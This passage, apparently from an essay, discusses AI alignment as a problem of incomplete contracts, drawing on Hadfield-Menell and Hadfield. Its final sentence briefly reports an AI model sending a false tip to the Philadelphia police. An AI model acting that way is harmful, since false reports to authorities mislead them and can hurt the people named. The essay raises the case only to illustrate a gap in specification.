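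A narrower part of the economic literature transfers better. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's goal to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Nearly all contracts between people have such gaps, and law and shared customs help fill them. For example, a contract to pick peas doesn't need a clause against taking them from the neighbour's field. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can supply the missing terms themselves.

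Such gaps can cause trouble even when the agent has no hidden aim, as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed.
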